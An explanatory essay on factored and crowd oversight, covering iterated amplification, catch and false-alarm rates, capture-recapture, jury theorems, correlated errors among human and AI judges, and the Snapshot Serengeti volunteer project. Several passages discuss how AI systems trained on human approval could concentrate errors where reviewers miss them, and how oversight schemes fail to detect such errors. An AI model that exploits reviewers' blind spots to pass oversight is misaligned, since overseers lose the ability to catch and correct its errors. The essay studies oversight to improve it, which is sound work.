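# What crowds of non-experts catch when oversight is split into small tasks

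## What does it mean to split oversight among non-experts?

Splitting oversight means cutting a large body of work into pieces, giving each piece to someone who sees little else, and combining the answers into a verdict on the whole. The checkers often have no professional training in the subject. Volunteers classify photographs of galaxies and wild animals this way, Wikipedia's editors review changes to the encyclopedia one at a time, and newspaper readers have examined British politicians' expense claims. AI safety researchers have proposed a similar arrangement for AI systems, which already produce more text and code than experts can read.

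A report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government shows the kinds of errors that checkers need to find. The 237-page report, published in July 2025, concerned a system for enforcing the obligations of welfare recipients. Deloitte had used generative AI to complete citations and to summarise a court case. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, discovered the problem after seeing a citation to an unfamiliar book, which was credited to a colleague but outside that colleague's field and turned out not to exist. Letters that Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released give the locations of the errors. The report cited the nonexistent book on pages 52, 58, 73, 78 and 88. It also cited a real article under the wrong title to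 support a principle of software design, though according to the complaint the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. The summary of the court case, on page 58, contained mistakes.

### Cutting by item, by place and by step

An organiser who wanted a crowd to check such a report could split it by item. Each footnote would become a separate task, in which a volunteer looks up whether the cited book or article exists. Wildlife projects divide their photographs in the same way, and volunteers can judge each picture independently of the others.

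Cutting by place gives each reader a stretch of continuous text, say three pages. The reader of page 58 gets the court case and can compare it with the judgment. Five readers come across the imaginary book, and none of them knows that the other four have seen it too. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes how a team of AI researchers cut text this way in 2021 to summarise entire books with a version of the language model GPT-3 that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time.

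Oversight can be split by reasoning step, so that each person checks one step of an argument. One person gets the article and the design principle, and judges only whether the article supports the principle. Another person assumes that the principle holds and judges whether the recommendation follows from it. The research organisation Ought (2020) tried this approach on short arguments about film reviews.

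How the work is split determines what a reviewer can notice. Rudge knew the field, but anyone could have checked the footnote against a library catalogue and found that the book was missing. This is a local error, meaning that a reviewer can find it from a single piece. It is much harder to tell whether the recommendations still hold without the bad references. Deloitte wrote that the corrections changed none of its findings, while the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had warned that the errors risked undermining "the substance and credibility of the analysis". A reviewer can't settle that disagreement from a single footnote, page or step. If the recommendations don't hold, that is a cross-piece error, which a reviewer can find only by comparing several pieces or noticing what all of them lack.

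### Where factored oversight comes from

Factored oversight means judging an AI system's output by splitting the judgment into small questions, each answered with little context, and combining the answers. The idea goes back to *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which proposed iterated amplification, a training method for tasks too large for a person to judge. A person breaks a question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the AI system, and combines the replies into an answer. The system then learns to produce that answer by itself. In the next round, the person works with copies of the improved system and can manage a harder question.

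In one of their examples, the question is what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document. The person doesn't need to read the document, because each subquestion depends on a smaller part of it than the last, until only isolated facts remain to look up.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The system learned from between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that broke up the questions, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But the researchers acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can break up interesting real tasks, because a hand-written program broke up the questions.

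Ought took up that human half of the problem. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the aim as solving difficult problems with "small and mostly context-free contributions" from agents who don't know the big picture. It starts with a thought experiment in which someone has fifteen minutes to answer a question and may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each with fifteen minutes of its own. Each copy then gets 100 assistants too, and so on down. The goal is to identify which questions would still be out of reach.

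Later proposals vary who judges. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks that are beyond any single expert. Its protocol collects "complementary" labels, which rule out an answer without identifying the right one, and uses a statistical estimator to turn these labels into a score for the AI system.

There is little direct evidence that these methods work on real AI output. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes their empirical validation as limited. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) say they know of no documented case in which a leading AI laboratory uses such a protocol in production. The need already exists, since they cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of the companies' new code.

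There is a long record of crowds making judgments. Crowd members have narrow views and uneven skill, and an organiser has to choose an aggregation rule, such as majority vote, to turn their many judgments into one verdict. Factored oversight has all of these features. Christiano and colleagues compare coordinating copies of an AI system to organising a team, and they take the success of human organisations as support for their main assumption.

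One weak point in the comparison is incentives. Human reviewers bring politics and conflicting preferences to the job, while the same researchers argue that copies of an AI system do not. A volunteer may enjoy looking at galaxies, a worker on piece rates wants to finish, and a villager who inspects a public project may be related to the contractor. The people whose work is reviewed can also have motives. An official who pads an invoice is hiding something from reviewers, a problem that volunteers looking at galaxies don't face.

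Scale is another difference. A photo archive can wait for volunteers, but AI systems produce new work continuously. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect this volume to make reviewers rush.

The more serious argument from Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute is that training leaves errors concentrated where reviewers are weakest. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which discourages the errors reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people rarely make. For example, a system that writes a test for deceptive behaviour might put the test's purpose in the file name, where the model being tested can read it.

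Splitting a task helps only if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, which is not guaranteed. Bowkis and colleagues call it an open question how far this holds for AI safety research. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) adds that subtasks can lose the context a reviewer would need.

So if crowds miss some type of error in ordinary human work, there is little reason to expect them to catch it in the work of a system that has learned from their approval. A high catch rate on human errors is weaker evidence that they would catch the system's errors.

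### Catch rate, false alarm rate and prevalence

The catch rate is the share of errors that a review finds. The false alarm rate is the share of error-free pieces that it wrongly flags. Prevalence, the share of pieces that contain an error, depends on the work rather than the reviewers, but it strongly affects what share of their flags are correct. The table shows two batches reviewed by one imaginary crowd with a catch rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

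| | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pieces with an error | 20 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 15 | 150 |
| Errors missed | 5 | 50 |
| Sound pieces flagged | 49 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 15 of 64 (23%) | 150 of 190 (79%) |

The crowd is equally skilled in both columns, but in the first, more than three in four flags are mistaken, and whoever has to follow them up may soon stop checking them. Overall accuracy does not show this. A reviewer who approved the whole first batch unread would be right 98% of the time and would catch nothing.

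Computer scientists usually call the catch rate "recall" and the share of flags that mark real errors "precision". Ought treats accepting a claim as the positive result, so its "false positive" is a false claim that the reviewers accepted, which is a missed error.

### Counting the errors that nobody found

Mistaken flags are fairly easy to count, since someone can recheck each flag. The catch rate is harder to measure, because it depends on the total number of errors, including those nobody has noticed. The corrections to the Deloitte report, for example, cover the errors that Rudge and Deloitte's own reviewers found, but don't show how many remain. For the same reason, a rise in reported errors can come from worse work or from closer reading.

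Measuring a catch rate requires ground truth, an independent standard for judging whether a reviewer's verdict is right. The obvious way to get it is to have experts re-check the work. *To Err Is Human* (2025) examined all 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published papers, and so measured what share of the flags were real. Checking flags doesn't reveal misses, so experts must also read pieces that the reviewers approved, and when errors are rare they have to read many. In the first column of the table, the crowd approves 936 pieces, five of them bad. An expert choosing from those 936 at random would have to read about 345 for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the five.

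Bodkin and colleagues did a similar calculation for oral examinations that test whether researchers understand the AI-written work they are responsible for. If 5% of cases would fail, 45 random examinations have a 90% chance of catching at least one failure, and 90 examinations have a 99% chance.

Experts also disagree and overlook things. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, rejected human peer review as a standard because its quality varies so widely. Litvak instead planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and counted how many AI reviewers found. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions, such as the removal of one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

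A test that uses planted errors is limited by the choices of whoever planted them. Litvak's first set proved so easy that it was useless as a test. Even for the harder set, nobody knows how closely the errors resemble natural ones, or how common each type is in real papers. The study also did not measure false alarms. *To Err Is Human* combined the two approaches, re-checking flags to measure precision and planting 90 mistakes in 15 papers to measure the catch rate.

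Some work leaves evidence that can be measured with instruments, without a reviewer's help. Engineers can cut a core out of a finished road and compare the material in it with the invoices. In software, automatic records can serve the same purpose. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, set out to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from its logs. The test environment kept a separate ledger of every action, which was not used in making the estimate. Such measurements don't depend on anyone's judgment, so they make the best ground truth where they exist, but they answer only narrow questions. A core sample can show how much gravel is in a road but not whether the village needed the road, and an AI-written argument contains nothing that can be measured this way.

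Even without any of these standards, two reviewers who read the same work separately can produce an estimate of how much they both missed. El Emam and Laitenberger explain that biologists developed the method to estimate the size of animal populations, and software engineers adopted it to estimate the number of defects in a document and decide whether it needs another inspection. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's introduction to software engineering to 1992.

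Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 are common to both. The second reviewer has found 10 of the first one's 20, or half. If the second reviewer is just as good on the errors that the first one missed, then the 15 finds are half of everything there is, and the total is 30:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the two know of 25 different errors (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain. A common correction for small counts adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, which gives an estimated total of 29.5.

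The estimate depends on that "if". Suppose the document contains 60 errors, 20 conspicuous and 40 subtle. The first reviewer catches 80% of the conspicuous errors and 10% of the subtle ones, which makes 16 + 4 = 20. The second catches 60% and 7.5%, which makes 12 + 3 = 15. Even if they work independently, they will both find about 9.6 of the conspicuous errors and 0.3 of the subtle ones, or about 10 in total. These are the same three numbers as before, so the formula again gives 30, though the true total is 60. The overlap is large because both reviewers find the easy errors, which makes the review look more thorough than it was. If neither reviewer could see the subtle errors at all, the estimate would leave them out, however many there were.

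Real data show the same bias. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), AI models reviewed material with 150 known errors. One review found 56, another found 64, and 35 were found by both. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of about 102 errors. The two reviews together found 85, so the formula implies that about 17 were missed, when 65 were. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, likewise found that the method underestimates the faults left in inspected software. Automatic detectors of AI-written text have the same problem. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the misses of two detectors had a correlation of 0.27 on one test set, which biases the estimated share of AI text downward.

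Versions of the method that use three lists have the same problem. Theodoro simulated logs that lost a fifth more of the actions that one of the three records could not capture. The estimate's 95% interval then contained the true count in only 19% of trials, and it was barely wider than before, so an auditor would have had no warning. The method always needs some assumption about how the lists depend on one another, and an auditor cannot test that assumption from the lists alone.

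False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If 4 of the first reviewer's 20 finds and 3 of the second's 15 were not errors, and none of these was among the ten they had in common, the estimate should have been 16 × 12 / 10, or about 19, rather than 30. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where misreading a genetic sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody ever catches again, so the population looks larger than it is. After the false finds are removed, the estimate is best read as a probable minimum, provided the reviewers were looking for the same things. Reviewers with different checklists find fewer errors in common, which inflates the estimate. If each piece goes to only one reader, there is no overlap and the formula cannot be applied.

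## When do many weak judgments add up to a reliable one?

Sending each piece to five readers costs five times as much as sending it to one. The overlap helps to estimate what everyone missed, but most organisers want it because they expect a group's vote to be more reliable than one person's opinion. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a version of this in 1785, and the assumptions in his proof show when a group's vote may not be more reliable.

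### Condorcet's jury theorem

The jury theorem applies when a group decides by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and that whether one voter is right doesn't affect whether another is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls the first assumption competence and the second independence. If both hold, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

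Suppose five reviewers each have a 70% chance of judging a footnote correctly. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which reviewers are right. The total is 0.837, so the majority is right 84% of the time. With 25 such reviewers, it would be right 98% of the time.

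But voting amplifies whatever tendency the voters have. If each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among five is right 32% of the time (0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010), and a majority vote among 25 is right only 15% of the time. People do worse than a coin toss when something misleads them, such as a forged invoice that looks tidier than a real one.

Most batches will contain some of each. Say that reviewers are right 70% of the time on four pieces in five and 40% of the time on the rest. The average reviewer is right 64% of the time, and anyone who put that average into Condorcet's theorem would expect a huge crowd to be nearly infallible. Five reviewers actually reach 73% and 25 reach 82%, but an unlimited crowd gets 80%, because it is right about every ordinary piece and wrong about every misleading one. (It does slightly worse than the 25 because a smaller group sometimes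 gets a misleading piece right by luck.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between the two assumptions. Reviewers' errors look independent only after we hold fixed everything that influences all the reviewers, including misleading evidence. But the reviewers are not competent on the pieces where the evidence is misleading. So the assumptions are almost never justified together, and no crowd can be more reliable than the evidence its members share. If training leaves an AI system with the errors that people tend to approve, as researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue, those errors are in the 40% group, where extra reviewers make the verdict worse.

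A majority vote can raise overall accuracy while lowering the catch rate. Suppose one piece in a hundred contains an error, and reviewers working independently each have a catch rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Each reviewer is right 94% of the time. A majority of five is right 99% of the time but catches only 32% of the errors. For voting to help on both kinds of piece, reviewers must be right more often than wrong on the pieces with errors as well as on the sound ones.

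When reviewers differ in skill, a majority vote can also be less reliable than the best reviewer alone. If a reviewer who is right 90% of the time is joined by two who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker reviewers overrule the better one's correct judgments more often than they correct that reviewer's mistakes.

### Correlated errors and the effective number of reviewers

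Reviewers who work separately can still make correlated errors, because they may speak the same language, have learned the same rules of thumb or be looking at the same blurred photograph. The volunteers of Galaxy Zoo, a project that classifies photographs of galaxies, worked separately but shared a bias in judging which way spirals turn.

Statisticians describe such dependence with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one reviewer's error reveals nothing about another's, and 1 if they always err together. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which concerns people's ratings of AI answers, gives the variance of the average of n judgments as

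variance = (σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where σ² is the variance of one judgment. For m independent judgments the variance is just σ² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent reviewers that would supply an equally precise average:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The expression in square brackets is a "design effect", a term the statistician Leslie Kish coined in 1965 for survey samples, according to the UN Statistics Division. Clemen and Winkler (1985) likewise showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

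| Reviewers | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 4.98 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |

As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.2, a crowd of any size is therefore equivalent to at most five independent reviewers, and ten people provide most of the benefit of a thousand.

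Workers' errors can be correlated even when the workers share no prejudice. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) points out that differences in task difficulty are enough, since one worker's error suggests that the task was hard and that others got it wrong too. In the mixed batch above, where reviewers are right 70% of the time on some pieces and 40% on others, the correlation is 0.06 even if they judge each piece independently.

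*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used sets of sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled, for example by deciding whether the first sentence implied the second. Ten labels drawn from these people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. Those figures imply correlations between people of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, which would limit a crowd of any size to the equivalent of between 6 and 12 independent reviewers. Even this limit is probably too high, because Kohli took the majority label of the same 100 people as ground truth, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as a correct answer.

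AI reviewers are more alike than people are. This matters for factored oversight because Christiano and colleagues' original proposal gives the subquestions to copies of one system. Kohli's panel of nine AI models from seven model families was equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if errors were independent.

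More capable models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI models to pick the better of two responses. Ten judgments from small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right far more often, 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Changing only the random seed in a model's training did little to make errors independent. Two versions trained this way had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

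The effective number measures the precision of an average, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how often a majority will be right. Their three leading models were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges and a mixed panel of eleven to 3.8, but on one test the majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time and that of the eleven 91.5%. A high effective number can also lead readers to expect too much accuracy, as in the mixed batch. Its correlation of 0.06 allows up to 16 effective reviewers, and 15 independent reviewers who were each right 64% of the time would give a correct majority in about 87% of cases. The large crowd stays at 80% because its errors are concentrated on the misleading pieces.

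How the errors are distributed among the reviewers also matters. Hossain and colleagues found that if a smaller group of judges shares a weakness, the average correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable.

Whether a correlated panel is worth using depends partly on whether a better single judge is available. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 AI judges of product data that was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every member. Kohli found the reverse on one dataset, where the nine models together scored 77.7% and the best one alone scored 84.2%. However, an organiser needs ground truth to identify the best judge before using it alone.

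Some correlation between votes comes from how an organiser collects them. *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021) studies a scheme that keeps asking people until one answer leads by a set number of votes. In simulations where each vote had some chance of repeating the previous one, the quality of the verdicts closely matched the theory's prediction when that chance was 5%. At 30%, it differed from the prediction by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Copying also ended the voting sooner, so the organiser would have seen a quick consensus. Hiding earlier votes prevents this copying, but people can still make the same mistake when a photograph misleads them all.

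### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Majority vote gives careful and careless reviewers equal weight. With an answer key an organiser could measure each person's accuracy and weight the votes accordingly, but someone who had the full key would not need the crowd. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, met the problem in patient records, where observers make mistakes and nobody knows the "true" response. Their solution estimates the reviewers' error rates and the true answers together. *DAiSEE* (2016), which applied the method to video clips that several people had labelled for boredom and engagement, presents it as a loop. For reviewers who flag errors, it runs as follows:

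1. Guess which pieces contain an error, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and work out the prevalence and each reviewer's catch rate and false alarm rate.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each piece contains an error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In the third step, each vote multiplies the odds that the piece contains an error. Suppose that prevalence is 20%, which makes the starting odds 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Ana has a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Ben and Cleo each have a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 30%. If Ana flags a piece and the others approve it, the odds become

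0.25 × (0.90 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.70) × (0.40 / 0.70) = 1.47

which is a probability of 60%. Majority vote would have passed the piece. If Ben and Cleo flag a piece that Ana approves, the probability is under 10%, though majority vote would have rejected it.

The loop can identify Ana as the best reviewer even when nobody knows the answers, because it uses how often the reviewers agree with each other. For simplicity, suppose each reviewer has a single accuracy p across all pieces, and define their score as c = 2p − 1, so that someone who guesses scores 0 and a perfect reviewer scores 1. If two reviewers err independently and agree on a share q of pieces, then 2q − 1 equals the product of their scores. Say Ana agrees with Ben on 66% of pieces and with Cleo on 66%, while Ben and Cleo agree on 58%. The products are then 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16, and the only positive scores that fit are 0.8 for Ana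 and 0.4 for each of the other two. These scores mean that Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Cleo are each right 70% of the time.

If Cleo instead copies Ben, both are still right 70% of the time and each still agrees with Ana on 66% of pieces, but they agree with each other on all of them. The same equations now give estimated accuracies of 100% for Ben and Cleo and 66% for Ana. As *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, the key assumption of Dawid and Skene's model is that reviewers' answers are independent once the true answer is fixed. When that assumption fails, the method can overestimate the accuracy of reviewers who share errors and give their answers extra weight. Kohli saw a mild case of this with the nine AI judges. On one dataset, Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% and majority vote scored 72.0%. On another, Dawid and Skene's method did slightly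 better.

The agreement rates also fit a second solution, in which every score has the opposite sign. Reversing all the signs leaves the products unchanged, so the data fit equally well if all three reviewers are usually wrong and every label is the opposite of what they think. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, rule out this second solution by requiring every reviewer to be at least as good as chance. That requirement is sensible for a crowd with a few careless members, but it gives the wrong answer if most reviewers are below chance, a case that Han and colleagues call an open problem.

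Another weakness is that the original model treats all items as equally hard. Han and colleagues tested it on about 4,000 dental X-rays that the same five dentists had checked for early decay. When they fitted the model and used it to simulate new votes, the simulated dentists disagreed more often than the real ones. Versions that also estimated each X-ray's difficulty matched the dentists well. But for nearly 200 paid online workers who judged pairs of sentences, none of the 18 versions reproduced the spread of votes across items well.

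Catch rates are hard to estimate when errors are rare. If 1% of pieces contain an error, a volunteer who reads 100 will see about one, which is too few to show how often that volunteer catches errors. An organiser can get around this by planting errors or by having experts label a small sample. Hossain and colleagues recommend using such a sample to find the mistakes that reviewers share and to choose the aggregation rule. When they applied their selection procedure to eight new datasets, with 100 labelled examples from each, it selected plain majority vote every time. More elaborate rules may therefore often be unnecessary, but an organiser needs some pieces with known answers to check whether they are.

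### Flags when errors are rare

When errors are rare, mistaken flags outnumber real ones, as in the earlier batch with 20 errors, even if the crowd is more skilled. If 10 of 1,000 pieces contain an error and a crowd catches 90% of them, with the same false alarm rate of 5%, it flags 9 bad pieces and about 49 of the 990 sound ones. About 15% of its flags are real.

Even with a catch rate of 100%, only 17% of the flags would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise the share to nearly half, because there are so many sound pieces that can be flagged by mistake.

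The 58 flags are still useful to an expert who has time to read only 58 pieces. The expert would find nine errors among the flagged pieces, compared with fewer than one on average in a random selection of 58. The flags become a problem if they automatically trigger an action, such as rejecting the work or accusing its author.

A common remedy is to send flagged pieces to a second reviewer. If this reviewer has the same two rates and errs independently, about 8 real errors and 2 or 3 mistaken flags remain, so roughly three in four of the remaining flags are real, but the catch rate falls from 90% to 81%. The gain again depends on independence. Many sound pieces are flagged because they look suspicious, and they will look suspicious to the next person too. If the second reviewer repeats half of the mistaken flags, only about a quarter of the remaining flags will be real.

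### Majority vote and the weakest link

So far the votes have all been about the same piece. Factored oversight also has to combine verdicts on different pieces, and majority vote makes little sense for that, because an argument with 19 valid steps and one invalid step has not established its conclusion. The weakest-link rule, which rejects the whole argument if reviewers judge any step invalid, fits better.

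The drawback of rejecting an argument when any step is flagged is that false alarms accumulate. If one reviewer checks each step with a false alarm rate of 5%, a sound argument of 20 steps passes with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and is rejected the other 64% of the time. To reject fewer than 10% of sound arguments of this length, the false alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.5%.

An organiser can use both rules by having several reviewers decide each step by majority, then applying the weakest-link rule to the whole. The table assumes 20 steps, independent reviewers, a catch rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

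| Rule | Sound arguments rejected | Arguments with one bad step rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per step, reject if most steps are flagged | about 0% | about 0% |
| One reviewer per step, reject if any step is flagged | 64% | 91% |
| Five reviewers per step, reject if a majority flags any step | 2% | 90% |

The combination in the bottom row is far better, but it needs 100 judgments per argument instead of 20, and it depends on Condorcet's assumptions. If the bad step is persuasive enough that each reviewer has only a 40% chance of catching it, the combined rule rejects the argument 33% of the time. If one sound step in 50 is so awkwardly worded that most people flag it, the rule rejects about a third of sound arguments, however many reviewers look at each step. Because the choice of rule can change the figures this much, a catch rate for a split argument means little unless the rule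 is also reported. Ought's results on arguments about film reviews did change with the rule.

Voting step by step can also overrule the reviewers who have noticed a problem. If five reviewers read a three-step argument, one might reject only the first step, another only the second and a third only the last, while the other two accept everything. Each step passes by four votes to one, so the combined rule accepts the argument, although three of the five reviewers think it fails. The rule is right to overrule the three if they are making scattered mistakes, but if each knows something about one step that the others do not, it discards the only useful votes. Rules that count agreement only between groups who usually disagree are one attempt to tell real support from shared error, but they too would discard a lone dissenter's vote. And when each reviewer sees only one step, nobody can tell that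 most of the crowd would have rejected the whole argument.

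## What do citizen scientists get right, and what happens to rare cases?

A volunteer who classifies photographs is better placed to judge correctly than someone who checks one step of an argument, because most of the evidence is in the picture and nobody has arranged the picture to fool the volunteer. Splitting work among non-experts should therefore be most likely to succeed on tasks like this.

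### Snapshot Serengeti

In 2010 ecologists began running automatic cameras, eventually 225 of them, in Serengeti National Park in Tanzania. By May 2013 the cameras had produced 1.2 million image sets, each with one to three photographs taken within about a second. More than 28,000 registered volunteers and about 40,000 unregistered ones made 10.8 million classifications of these images on a website (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2015, *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species*).

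The volunteers had a short tutorial and took no test. For each set, they chose from a list of 48 species and groups, using filters such as horn shape, then counted the animals and noted their behaviour. They could click "nothing here" but not "I don't know", which people had overused in a prototype. The website retired a set if its first five answers were "nothing here" or if it collected ten such answers in all. Otherwise it retired the set after ten matching identifications, or after 25 identifications of any kind. Volunteers classified sets faster than the cameras produced them, so the website showed most sets with animals again, and these ended up with about 27 classifications each.

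The aggregation rule was plurality, so the species with the most votes won even if it had less than half of them. For example, if wildebeest got seven votes, buffalo five and topi (a large antelope) three, the classification would be wildebeest.

*A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) compared these verdicts with experts' identifications of 3,829 randomly chosen images and found that they agreed on 97.9%. The 2015 paper reported 96.6% for a slightly larger sample, which included photographs of two species together where the crowd sometimes reported only one. Individual volunteers were right about 85% of the time. Experts also get tired and click the wrong button when they look through thousands of photographs, and individually they were right 96.6% of the time, slightly less often than the volunteers'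 combined vote.

The ground truth slightly overstates the crowd's accuracy. Two senior researchers made the final decision only on images where an expert disagreed with the crowd or reported difficulty, so if an expert and the crowd made the same mistake on an image that seemed easy, it counted as a correct answer. The experts also looked only at images with animals, so the agreement rates leave out any animals that volunteers missed in the nearly 880,000 sets they marked as empty.

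To find out how many volunteers an image needs, Swanson and colleagues randomly sampled from the votes each image already had. Five votes gave about 90% accuracy, ten gave 95%, and accuracy levelled off near 98% after 20. If every image were equally hard, a majority of five volunteers who were each right 85% of the time would be right 97% of the time. The actual figure for five votes is closer to 90% because the errors are concentrated on hard images, as in the mixed batch described earlier.

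The votes also reveal which images are hard. Swanson and colleagues measured disagreement with an index called evenness:

evenness = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln S

Here S is the number of different species that volunteers named for the image, and pᵢ is the share of votes for species i. Evenness is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes split equally. One photograph of an impala drew 22 identifications spread over six species. Impala, Grant's gazelle and dik-dik, a tiny antelope, got five votes each, and the evenness was 0.95. The crowd was right on 99.8% of images when evenness was below 0.5, and on 71% when it was above 0.75. A project with limited expert time can therefore send the disputed images to experts and accept most of the others.

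Volunteers were much worse at counting animals than at naming them. The crowd's count matched the experts' on 97.5% of the sets with a single animal but on only 19% of those with ten. When more than one expert counted the same image, they disagreed about a quarter of the time. Where volunteers' counts varied widely, they tended to form two clusters, presumably because some people counted only the animals in the foreground and others counted all of them. In those cases, the median could be wrong both for the foreground and for the whole image.

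### Common animals and rare ones

Wildebeest and zebra made up about 60% of the sightings in the experts' 2015 sample, so the overall agreement rate depends mostly on how well volunteers recognise those two. The table gives the crowd's catch rate for them and for some less common animals. The sightings in the middle column come from the crowd's classifications of the whole collection.

| Species | Sightings in the collection | Correct, of those the experts identified |
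|---|---|---|
| Wildebeest | 100,660 | 1,727 of 1,740 (99%) |
| Zebra | 70,577 | 885 of 888 (over 99%) |
| Thomson's gazelle | 41,420 | 197 of 199 (99%) |
| Grant's gazelle | 7,723 | 55 of 67 (82%) |
| Topi | 2,299 | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Jackal | 561 | 1 of 3 |
| Porcupine | 288 | 8 of 8 |
| Aardwolf | 162 | 1 of 2 |

Grant's and Thomson's gazelles look alike, and one of the most common mistakes was to call a Grant's gazelle a Thomson's. Thomson's is the sensible guess for a volunteer who can't tell them apart, since it is about five times as common in the collection. But if most volunteers guess that way, the crowd misses the Grant's gazelles, and the overall accuracy hardly changes.

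The samples for the rarest species are too small to support many conclusions, so for the 2016 paper Swanson and colleagues had experts check extra images that the crowd had labelled as rare species. Excluding the species that volunteers always got right, both misses and false alarms increased with rarity. The crowd's usual error with jackals, aardwolves and topi was to miss them, and additional votes helped up to about ten but did little after that. With civets, genets and striped hyenas, the crowd more often reported an animal that wasn't there, and accuracy stayed low even with 30 votes.

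The researchers suggest that volunteers get few chances to learn what rare animals look like and are especially eager to report one. Even a low error rate can also make a large share of a rare species' records false. The crowd identified 27 genets among roughly 320,000 image sets with animals. If it mistook one in 20,000 of the other animals for a genet, about 16 of those 27 records would be false.

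Volunteers always recognised porcupines and waterbuck, which are distinctive, though both appeared in only a few hundred sets. Volunteers have trouble with rare animals that resemble common ones, so organisers can look for missed cases among the lookalikes. For example, an expert could look for overlooked aardwolves in the disputed images of animals that volunteers confuse with them.

Some errors came from the form. Of the 79 images on which the crowd and the experts differed in 2016, 29 were too unclear for the experts to identify, but volunteers had no way to report that. The 2015 sample included a duiker, a small antelope missing from the list of 48 options. Every volunteer who saw it had to give a wrong answer, and more votes could not have corrected the error.

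Other projects don't necessarily match the success in the Serengeti. Swanson and colleagues cite accuracies of 85% to 95% for other projects, even with trained volunteers. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* reports that accuracy also depends on camera setup and habitat.

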